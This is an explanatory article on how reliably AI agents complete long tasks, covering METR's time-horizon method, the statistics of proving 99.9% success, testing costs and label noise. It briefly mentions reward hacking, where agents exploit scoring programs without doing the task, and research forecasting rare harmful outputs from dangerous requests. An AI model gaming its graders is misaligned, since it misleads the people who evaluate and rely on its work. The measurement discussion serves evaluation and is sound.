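# Measuring the Reliability of AI Agents on Long Tasks

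## What a success rate on a long task means and how the time horizon is computed

An AI agent is an AI model together with software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget. By 2026 agents could complete some programming tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. How often they succeed matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because someone has to check everything it produces if it fails one time in twenty, but perhaps not if it fails one time in a thousand. Reliability here means a high probability of success on every run of the tasks an agent is able to do.

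An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. This measure, developed by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, is the best-known measure of agent progress. One claim about reliability is that very high success rates are costly to verify on long tasks. Another is that an agent's reliability can improve while its time horizon stays the same. Testing either claim requires knowing exactly what a success rate measures and how METR calculates a time horizon from an agent's successes and failures.

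### Runs, success rates and nines

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and it counts as either a success or a failure. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed. People use the term both for the rate on one task attempted many times and for an average over many tasks, often without saying which they mean.

Engineers count high success rates in nines, so 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. The difference between two nines and three is hard to notice on a single task but obvious over a long chain of tasks. Suppose a job consists of 100 tasks in a row, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent. At 99% per task, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9%, the probability is 0.999^100, or about 90%. At 95%, it is about 0.6%, or roughly one job in 170.

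Adams used this kind of reasoning in a LessWrong post to ask METR for a 99.9% figure alongside its 50% and 80% ones. The post compares agents to self-driving cars, where engineers have more or less solved each component but the combined components still do not make a robust product. The arithmetic assumes that one failed task makes the whole job fail. If something detects each failure and allows one independent retry, an agent with a 99% success rate on each step gets through each step with probability 99.99%, and through the chain of 100 with probability 99%. Very high success rates therefore matter most where mistakes are hard to catch. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the time horizon work, writes in a January 2026 note for METR that some tasks that are reliability-critical and hard to verify are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

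### Timing people

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and gave examples of tasks of different lengths. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, after inferring the conversion rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom graphics processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

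For most tasks, METR gets these numbers by timing paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average and attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein explained that timing random people would give uninteresting numbers because they don't do this work.

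METR then takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one slow worker. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about two and a half hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and forty minutes. METR excludes failed attempts. Rein acknowledges that this discards information, since an expert's failure is some evidence that a task is hard, but he thinks METR would need many more attempts per task to use that information well.

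How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One issue took 81 minutes instead of 5. Human time as METR measures it is therefore closer to the time a new hire or freelancer would need than to the time needed by someone who knows the project.

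An eight-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures.

The same page restricts what counts as one task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The parts of a long task must be connected, as in debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems. METR therefore counts a batch of 100 separate small jobs as a short task done 100 times, and the time horizon does not measure the chance of completing the whole batch without a failure.

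### From runs to a curve

To test an agent, METR picks a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six independent times on each task in the main set (the original paper used about eight runs). Every run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. A program in the task environment scores the result. If the score is graded, such as one based on how fast a piece of code runs, METR converts it into success or failure using a threshold that represents human performance, so partial progress usually earns no credit. Staff also search the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring program without doing the task, and human reviewers decide the final score of suspicious runs.

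The results fall off with human time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first announcement of the method, reported that the models of that period succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks above about four hours. To summarise such a decline, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

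log(p/(1-p)) = a - b·log2(t)

where t is human time, p is the predicted success rate on tasks of that length, and the first logarithm is the natural one. The left-hand side is the log of the odds of success. The number a sets the agent's general level. The number b is the slope: every doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by b. With b = 0.6, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55.

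METR fits the curve by finding the values of a and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that one large family doesn't dominate the curve.

A time horizon is a reading taken from the finished curve, namely the human time at which it crosses a chosen success rate. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so a = b·log2(t). Eight hours is 480 minutes, log2(480) is 8.91, and a comes to 5.34. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, with a logarithm of 1.386. Then

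1.386 = 5.34 - 0.6·log2(t)

which gives log2(t) = 6.60 and t = 97 minutes. So the agent with the eight-hour headline has an 80% horizon of just over an hour and a half. The same curve predicts a success rate of 86% on one-hour tasks, 65% on four-hour tasks and 35% on tasks of 16 hours.

There is a shorter route to the 97 minutes. Moving from even odds to 4 to 1 takes 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 halvings of human time, which is a factor of about five. That factor depends on the slope alone. With a slope of 1.0 the 80% horizon of the same eight-hour agent would be about three hours, and with a slope of 0.4 it would be 43 minutes. (In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the curve with natural logarithms throughout, so that a slope of 0.6 per doubling appears there as about 0.87.)

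A slope of 0.6 is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.69 and 0.54. They also found that from 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. Since the ratio between the horizons depends only on the slope b, these similar growth rates mean that the slope cannot have changed much over those years, at least on average.

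METR uses a 50% success rate for its headline time horizon because a limited set of tasks can estimate the horizon most robustly at that level. Kwa and colleagues explain that measuring it at 95% and above would require very large task sets with almost no label noise (wrong scores caused by broken or unfair tasks and graders).

### The Time Horizon 1.1 suite

METR's current figures are based on a task set that its *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced in January 2026. The set has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original, grouped into 79 families. Of the 228 tasks, 66 are single-step questions that take a person seconds, 157 are software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST, and 5 are day-long machine learning research problems from RE-Bench.

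Only 31 tasks in the suite have a human time of eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just 5 of them. The times for the other 26 are estimates. Across the whole suite, a larger share of the times is measured. Nguyen and Fithian count about four timed human attempts on a typical task, and find that 29% of tasks use an expert's estimate instead of measured times.

Because there are so few long tasks, the horizon estimates for strong agents have wide confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. More runs would not narrow that interval much, because the most important source of uncertainty, according to METR, is which tasks happen to be in the suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it considers measurements above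 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

### What 50% means for a single task

The p in the formula is an average over tasks of similar length. A 50% horizon of two hours could therefore describe an agent that has an even chance on every two-hour task, or one that always solves half of them and never solves the other half. In practice, agents show a mixture of the two. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, made a stronger claim in a 2026 conversation that appears in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, saying that on almost all tasks models succeed every time or fail every time. The two descriptions are compatible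 if mixed results cluster around an agent's horizon, as one would expect, and are rare on much easier and much harder tasks.

The difference is large for somebody deciding what to delegate. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks is useful once its user learns which half, while an agent with an even chance on every task needs checking every time. High success rates are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an agent averages 99% over many tasks, and a company picks one of those tasks at random to run 100 times. If the agent has a 99% chance of success on each run of any task, it completes all 100 runs with probability 37%. If it always succeeds on 99% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, the probability is 99%. Because the average is the same in both cases, they can only be told apart by running the same task repeatedly.

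Six runs are not many for judging whether an agent succeeds at a task every time. "Every time" in METR's data usually means six out of six, and an agent with a true success rate of 95% on a task would succeed in all six runs about 74% of the time.

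## How many runs it takes to show 99.9% success on one eight-hour task

Suppose a company wants an agent to do a nightly job that takes a skilled person eight hours, moving a batch of customer accounts from an old billing system to a new one and making the totals agree. The agent would work unsupervised, and the company can accept one failure in a thousand nights. The example is invented, but the arithmetic holds for any task that an agent can attempt repeatedly from the same starting point.

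The company would learn very little from six runs. An agent with a 90% success rate on the job completes six runs without a failure 53% of the time. A 99% agent does so 94% of the time, and a 99.9% agent does so 99.4% of the time. With six successes out of six, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 61%.

### Runs without a failure

Let p stand for the failure rate on the job. If the runs are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1-p)^n. The company wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand or worse, so it needs an n large enough that an agent failing that often would rarely produce a clean record. The usual meaning of "rarely" is 5% of the time:

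(1-p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1-p). The numerator is about -2.996, and for small p the denominator is about -p, so n is close to 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For p = 0.001, the rule gives 3,000 runs and the exact formula gives 2,995.

The company may prefer a test that forgives one failure. It then needs the probability of zero or one failures to be 5%:

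(1-p)^n + n·p·(1-p)^(n-1) = 0.05

The solution is close to 4.74/p, which makes the single failure expensive.

| Success rate to show, with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to show 99.9% success by 1,747, from 2,995 to 4,742. The company has to decide before it starts whether to allow one. If it plans for 2,995 runs with no failures and extends the test to 4,742 only after a failure, an agent with a success rate of exactly 99.9% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

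The longer test, which allows one failure in 4,742 runs, can still be worth running because the zero-failure test rejects many good agents. By design, an agent with a success rate of exactly 99.9% passes the zero-failure test 5% of the time. An agent at 99.95%, which fails half as often as the company can tolerate, passes 22% of the time. One at 99.99%, which fails a tenth as often as the company can tolerate, passes about 74% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would have to fail only about once in 28,000 runs. The longer test raises the 99.99% agent's chance of passing to 92%.

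### Telling two agents apart

Often a buyer doesn't need a guarantee and only wants to know which of two agents fails less. The standard formula for the number of runs per agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s1(1-s1) + s2(1-s2)] / (s1-s2)²

where s1 and s2 are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

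It takes about 385 runs per agent to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one, and about 1,060 per agent to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. The second gap is about one-eleventh as wide, but it needs less than three times as many runs because results vary much less when an agent nearly always succeeds. Over 1,060 runs each, the company would expect about eleven failures from the 99% agent and one from the 99.9% agent. These run counts are planning figures, because the formula treats failure counts as roughly bell-shaped, which is crude when the expected count is one. If the company ran the 99% and 99.9% agents only six times each, there would be a 94% chance that both succeeded on every run.

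Distinguishing an agent with a 95% success rate from one with a 99.9% rate takes about 160 runs of each, while distinguishing 99.9% from 99.99% takes about 10,600 runs of each.

### What the test would cost

Estimating the cost of these runs requires figures from benchmarks with long tasks. One is AA-Briefcase, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, it has 91 tasks in which an agent must produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos from the files of simulated projects that last several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an average cost per task of $17.79 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on its highest effort setting, and $22.30 for Claude Fable 5. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that strong models take between 11 and 28.5 minutes per task, with tools accounting for only about 12%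 of that time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer.

None of these tasks has a measured human completion time of eight hours, so using them as stand-ins for the billing job is an assumption. The estimate here also assumes that each run costs $20 and takes half an hour of machine time, and that a person spends 15 minutes grading each result. It values that person's time at $150 an hour, the rate METR (2026) used for skilled labour in a July note on how well agents optimise code. It leaves out the cost of building the task and its checks.

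| Success rate to show | Runs, no failure | Model cost | Machine time, one run after another | Human grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | $6,000 | 6 days | $11,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | $60,000 | 62 days | $112,000 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | $600,000 | 1.7 years | $1.1 million |

On these assumptions, human grading costs nearly twice as much as running the model. A cheaper method, which METR uses, is to have a program grade the runs and people review only the suspicious ones. If the program flags 5% of runs and two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every flagged run, grading for the 99.9% test costs about $11,000 instead of $112,000, and the whole test costs around $71,000.

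The grading program has to be more reliable than the agent. If it wrongly fails one good run in a thousand and nobody corrects it, a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-run test. If it instead misses half of all failures, an agent that succeeds 99.8% of the time appears to succeed 99.9% of the time.

Machine time is less of an obstacle, since a hundred copies of the task running at once would finish in 15 hours. In practice it would take longer. METR expects the roughly 1,000 runs of a full evaluation to take about a day in theory, but at least one or two weeks with restarts and checks, because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. In a zero-failure test, someone has to decide whether each such breakdown was the agent's failure or the server's. The company should write down the rule for deciding this before the test, because afterwards it will have a strong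 incentive to blame the server.

The $20 cost per run is the least certain number here. Less demanding tasks can cost much less. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025), which describes a project that runs many agents through the same benchmarks, reports 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, the 2,995 runs would cost $5,500. Tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, can cost far more. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that a single run of one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Running that task 2,995 times would cost $7.8 million and use 156 years of machine time, whereas Epoch AI runs each MirrorCode task on its leaderboard three times.

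The choice of scaffold also affects the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups by the Exgentic project, which found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. Prices for a given amount of text are falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, lists input and output rates 20% below those of Fable 5.1. But a tester who wants the best result an agent can produce may spend the saving on longer runs. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its cost data and learned that its headline figures are meant to show the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost.

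Because the company is repeating one task, it has to build and time only that task, and nearly all of its money goes on runs and on checking them. METR's David Rein told AXRP that creating METR's main set of tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of the work, and that paying people to attempt them cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Many runs or many tasks

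After 2,995 clean runs of the billing job, the company knows a good deal about how reliably the agent does that job, but almost nothing about how reliably it would do others. If the company wants an agent for office work in general, it has to account for variation between tasks as well as between runs.

Let s_i be the agent's success rate on task i, and s the average over all the tasks the company cares about. The variance of a single run on a randomly chosen task splits into two parts:

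s(1-s) = average of s_i(1-s_i) + variance of s_i

The first part is variation between runs of the same task, and the second is variation between tasks. The share that comes from differences between tasks is

ρ = (variance of s_i) / s(1-s)

which is also the correlation between two runs of the same task. If the company tries m tasks k times each, the variance of its estimated average is

[s(1-s)/(mk)] × [1 + (k-1)ρ]

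The effective sample size is therefore mk/[1 + (k-1)ρ], which is the number of independent runs, each on a fresh task, that would give an equally precise average. It equals the total number of runs, mk, when ρ = 0 and falls to the number of tasks, m, when ρ = 1, however often the company repeats them.

METR found that tasks near GPT-5's time horizon split about evenly between those it always, never and sometimes solved. If "sometimes" means half the time, the average success rate is 50%, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance between tasks is 0.167, so ρ, the share of variance between tasks, is roughly two thirds. Running thirty such tasks six times each gives 180 runs, but they estimate the average success rate only about as precisely as 42 independent runs. Repeating the same thirty tasks without limit would raise that to 45.

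Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's whole dataset. If an agent's success depended only on how long a task takes humans, and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. Their preferred statistical model accounts for this by drawing a separate success probability for each pairing of agent and task, even after allowing for how hard the task is. Extra runs of the same pairing carry redundant information, so the fit gives a pairing with many runs less weight than its number of runs would suggest.

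Near 100%, this distinction determines whether the company needs more tasks or more runs. Suppose an agent averages 99.9% because it always fails on one task in a thousand and always succeeds on the others. Then ρ is 1, repeating a task adds no information, and the company needs 2,995 different tasks to support the claim. That is thirteen times as many as METR's suite contains, and the need for more tasks is one of METR's reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. If the agent instead fails at random once in a thousand runs on every task, 2,995 runs of any one task would be enough, but the company can't know beforehand which case applies.

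Runs of a single task can be correlated too. A faulty software update or a slow server may spoil a whole evening's runs. If the company launches its runs in batches of 100, and two runs in the same batch have a correlation of 0.01, the same formula gives an effective sample size of about half the number of runs. Spreading the test over several weeks helps, but the supplier may change the model in the meantime.

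### Stopping early

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to stop at the first failure, since a zero-failure test can no longer be passed after that. The average number of runs is then [1 - (1-p)^n]/p, where p is the chance of failure on each run and n is the planned number of runs. An agent with a 95% success rate fails after 20 runs on average, which costs $400 in model fees at $20 a run. The average is about 100 runs for a 99% agent and about 950 for an agent at exactly 99.9%. A 99.99% agent averages about 2,590 runs, though it needs all 2,995 to pass.

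Early stopping therefore greatly reduces the number of runs needed to reject a bad agent, but saves almost none when the agent is good. No stopping rule can avoid this, because any rule that passed an agent after fewer than 2,995 clean runs would pass an agent with a success rate of exactly 99.9% more than 5% of the time.

More flexible sequential tests let an agent make up for a failure. In the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester updates a score after every run and stops when the score crosses an upper or lower limit. In a test of 99.9% against 99.99% success, each success adds 0.0009 to the score and each failure subtracts 2.3, so it takes about 2,560 successes to cancel one failure.

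These calculations assume a constant success rate and a stopping rule that the tester sets in advance. The rule must also cover repeat attempts. If a supplier keeps retaking the 2,995-run test after changes that have no effect, an agent with a 99.9% success rate has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Starting from the hard part

If the agent nearly always goes wrong in the last hour of the billing job, repeating the first seven hours in every run seems wasteful. The company could save the files and the agent's working history at the seven-hour mark and start its 2,995 runs from there. If the model's cost is proportional to the time a human would take, this would cut it from $60,000 to about $7,500.

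The saving comes entirely from assuming that the first seven hours are safe. If the company drops that assumption, it can save a checkpoint at the start of every hour and test each hour as a separate stage. The whole job succeeds only if all eight stages do, so its success rate is the product of the eight stage rates. To support a 99.9% success rate for the whole job, the company needs 2,995 clean runs of each stage. Each one-hour run costs an eighth as much as a full run, so the total cost is exactly the same as for 2,995 full runs.

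Restarting runs from saved checkpoints saves money when failures follow a rare state that the tester can recognise. Suppose the agent hits a locked database in 1% of runs and fails in 10% of those, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. The tester could make 1,000 full runs, save the state in the ten or so where the lock appears, and start ten new runs from each. This would estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 5,300 full runs. But the method misses every failure unrelated to the lock, and it relies on ten saved states being a fair sample of all the ways the database can lock.

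A checkpoint also has to contain the agent's own earlier work, including its mistakes. If the company prepares a clean seven-hour state by hand, the test will miss failures in hour eight caused by a misreading in hour two. The tasks in AA-Briefcase follow one another through a project, but Artificial Analysis has models complete each one in an independent run, without their submissions for earlier tasks, so the scores don't measure how well an agent handles its own earlier errors.

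### Extrapolating to failures that have not happened yet

A graded score gives more information than a pass or fail. In its July note, METR makes this point about optimisation tasks, where a continuous score can separate two models with fewer observations. If the billing job had a score with a pass mark, and the agent's results clustered far above it, the company could fit a curve to the scores and estimate how often one would fall below the mark. This works if failures are the lower tail of ordinary results. If an agent usually does excellent work but occasionally deletes the wrong table, a curve fitted to its good scores won't show how often that happens.

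A more developed method comes from research on harmful model outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a few hundred test prompts to predict whether any of many thousands of later prompts would make a model misbehave. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still comply on one attempt in a thousand, so they measured the probability of a bad output for each prompt. They then examined how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

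The method converts each prompt's probability q of producing the bad output into a score, -ln(-ln q), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. These scores fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and the method extends that line to larger numbers of prompts. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the bad output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. On the line, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies -ln q by the same factor, which is two thirds here. The forecast is then 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

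The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues list three main weaknesses. The line is fitted to ten points, so it depends on which prompts happen to be in the test set. The set may also be too small to reach the true tail, and the method assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones.

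The billing company would treat each night's batch of accounts as a prompt, and the method would estimate how likely the agent is to fail on the worst night in several years. This is arguably more useful than the failure rate on one fixed batch, since the accounts change every night, but it is difficult to measure. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular output directly from the model in a single pass. That isn't possible for an eight-hour job, because countless different sequences of actions end in failure, so the company would have to estimate each night's failure probability by running the job repeatedly. Testing a hundred nights with a hundred runs each would take 10,000 runs, or $200,000 at $20 a run, over three times the price of the plain test. Even then, most nights with a failure probability well below 1% would show no failures.

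Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the sampling this takes by abandoning prompts that are clearly not among the worst, or by using knowledge of what bad outputs look like to sample them more often, but leave both ideas to later work. Their forecasts are also too imprecise to certify a success rate, because an error of a factor of ten in a failure rate turns 99.9% into 99% or 99.99%. The forecasts are better suited to deciding how to allocate runs. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models should generate attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better one 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

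## METR's decision not to publish a 99% time horizon

METR wants to describe how agents perform across a range of software work, so unlike the billing company, it needs more tasks, which are harder to get than more runs. The LessWrong post requesting a 99.9% figure from METR suggested giving the agent many very short tasks and counting the failures as an inexpensive way to get one. METR explains on its page of current figures that even a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend much more on choices of method and on broken tasks. METR expects the true trend at higher success rates to resemble the 50% and 80% trends, which are very similar to each other.

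### Three hundred tasks for each length

In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each bucket of human completion time. That is almost exactly the number of runs without a failure that the rule of three requires for 99% success, except that each run has to be on a different task. Kwa doesn't define the width of a bucket. If each covered a fourfold range, five buckets would cover one minute to 17 hours and hold 1,500 tasks, compared with 228 in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. A 99.9% horizon would take about ten times as many tasks.

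The tasks have to be short because agents reach 99% only on work far shorter than their 50% horizon. For the agent in the first section, with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve reaches 99% at about two and a half minutes. METR's suite has 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, but most are single-step questions that METR wrote to place early models such as GPT-2 on the chart. Kwa considers them lower in quality than some easy benchmarks outside software. He argues that this did not harm the original study, because the long-run trend is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A 99% horizon for a 2026 agent, however, would depend heavily on tasks a few minutes long.

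Kwa wants the tasks to be diverse and realistic because a narrow set could miss the kind of task the agent fails on in actual use. Repeating a small set doesn't solve this. If METR ran 40 one-minute tasks 25 times each, an agent that fails every time on 1% of such tasks would have a 67% chance of succeeding in all 1,000 runs. With 300 different tasks run once each, the chance of no failures falls to 5%.

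METR doesn't explain why very short tasks are hard to time. One likely reason is that reading the instructions takes up much of a 30-second task, and a few seconds of distraction change the measured length by a large fraction.

### Broken tasks as a ceiling

Even a perfect agent fails a task whose grader rejects correct work. If 2% of tasks at every length are broken this way, a perfect agent scores 98% at every length, so its 99% horizon is zero, as is every other agent's. Kwa uses this example to argue that label noise would have to be far below 1%. METR's David Rein called such a limit a "noise ceiling" when he spoke to AXRP. Three broken tasks in a bucket of 300 limit a perfect agent to 99%. A bucket of 3,000 could contain at most two broken tasks to leave any room for measuring 99.9%.

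Few benchmarks are that clean. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming tasks from real software projects, and human reviewers screened the tasks for faults before its release. Epoch AI reports that when OpenAI audited part of it, many of the tests it checked still rejected correct solutions. METR has found faults in its own tasks too. When it moved to the 1.1 suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, almost a third in total. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error or an easy opening for reward hacking. Reward hacking produces the opposite kind of label noise from tests that reject correct solutions, because it lets failures count as successes.

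Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about 98% of the time on METR's 82 tasks under four minutes. One or two tasks that it never passes would account for the entire shortfall, so the percentage alone isn't enough to determine whether the failures come from the agent or from flaws in the tasks.

Label noise is more manageable than Kwa's example suggests, because reviewers can read the failed runs. An agent with a true success rate of 99% fails about three times on 300 tasks, so there are few failures to examine. But if reviewers may discard a task after seeing that the agent failed it, they can also excuse real mistakes. They would also have to check the 297 successes for bad work that the grader let through, which would take far more effort.

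### Sensitivity to the curve

Rare failures on easy tasks already affect the horizons that METR publishes. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole fitted curve shallower. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The curve became steeper, which nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours, but lowered the headline 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved.

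In the same note, METR tried multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that the agent has some chance of failing even the easiest task. METR chose the number with research on human reliability in mind, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If that is right, people have no 99.9% horizon either, at least on a single attempt without checking their work. For the eight-hour agent with a slope of 0.6, the multiplier would lower the 50% horizon by about 1% and cut the 99% horizon by more than half. With a multiplier of 0.99, the agent would have no 99% horizon. METR can hardly distinguish between multipliers that close together using its existing data.

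### What short tasks leave out

Even if METR built a large, clean set of one-minute tasks and an agent succeeded on 99.9% of them, that result would not determine the agent's success rate on long tasks. An eight-hour job might consist of 480 one-minute steps. If the failures are independent and any one of them ruins the job, the agent completes it 62% of the time. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, it completes the job 95% of the time. People constantly rely on this kind of repair. Few of them type with better than 99.9% accuracy per keystroke, but they can produce a clean page by fixing their typos.

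The true figure could also be below 62%. Over eight hours, an agent can forget a decision it made in the first hour, or build on an early misreading until the whole result is wrong. Neither can happen in a one-minute task that starts afresh. Very short tasks could therefore establish how often an agent makes basic mistakes, but someone would still have to test long tasks to learn how those mistakes affect the result.

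Kwa points out that METR's long tasks are all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require working with others. None of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person several times.

### What new tasks cost

Kwa says that making tasks and timing people on them are both "super expensive", and that the original project involved only the minimum work needed for a sufficiently robust result. Collecting human times for HCAST and RE-Bench, the two sources of METR's longer tasks, took several researcher-years, and the times are still incomplete.

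How much of this cost applies to a 99% horizon depends on the length of the tasks. Three successful human attempts at each of 300 one-minute tasks take 15 hours and cost $2,250 at $150 an hour. For eight-hour tasks, the same plan takes 7,200 hours and costs about $1.1 million, excluding failed attempts. Wages are therefore not a major obstacle to a short-task test. It is harder to create hundreds of short tasks that differ from each other, resemble real work and have flawless graders.

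Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and METR has done it for few of them. The 1.1 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but the number METR had timed people on fell from six to five. The other 84% have only an estimated time. According to METR's March note, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take anywhere from two hours to 32.

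In its progress report for February, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Agents were already too capable for those tasks to measure them well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Of 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

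The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours. By May, when METR warned about measurements above 16 hours, it could no longer estimate even a 50% time horizon for the best agents with much precision.

### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR released longer and more open-ended tasks, along with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but doesn't give the success rate behind that figure. The length of task that these models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

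The new doubling time on the longer tasks is about 110 days. On the 1.1 suite, METR had found doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of the new tasks call for judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They made some progress on the design task. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier METR had rated every model clearly below it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify.

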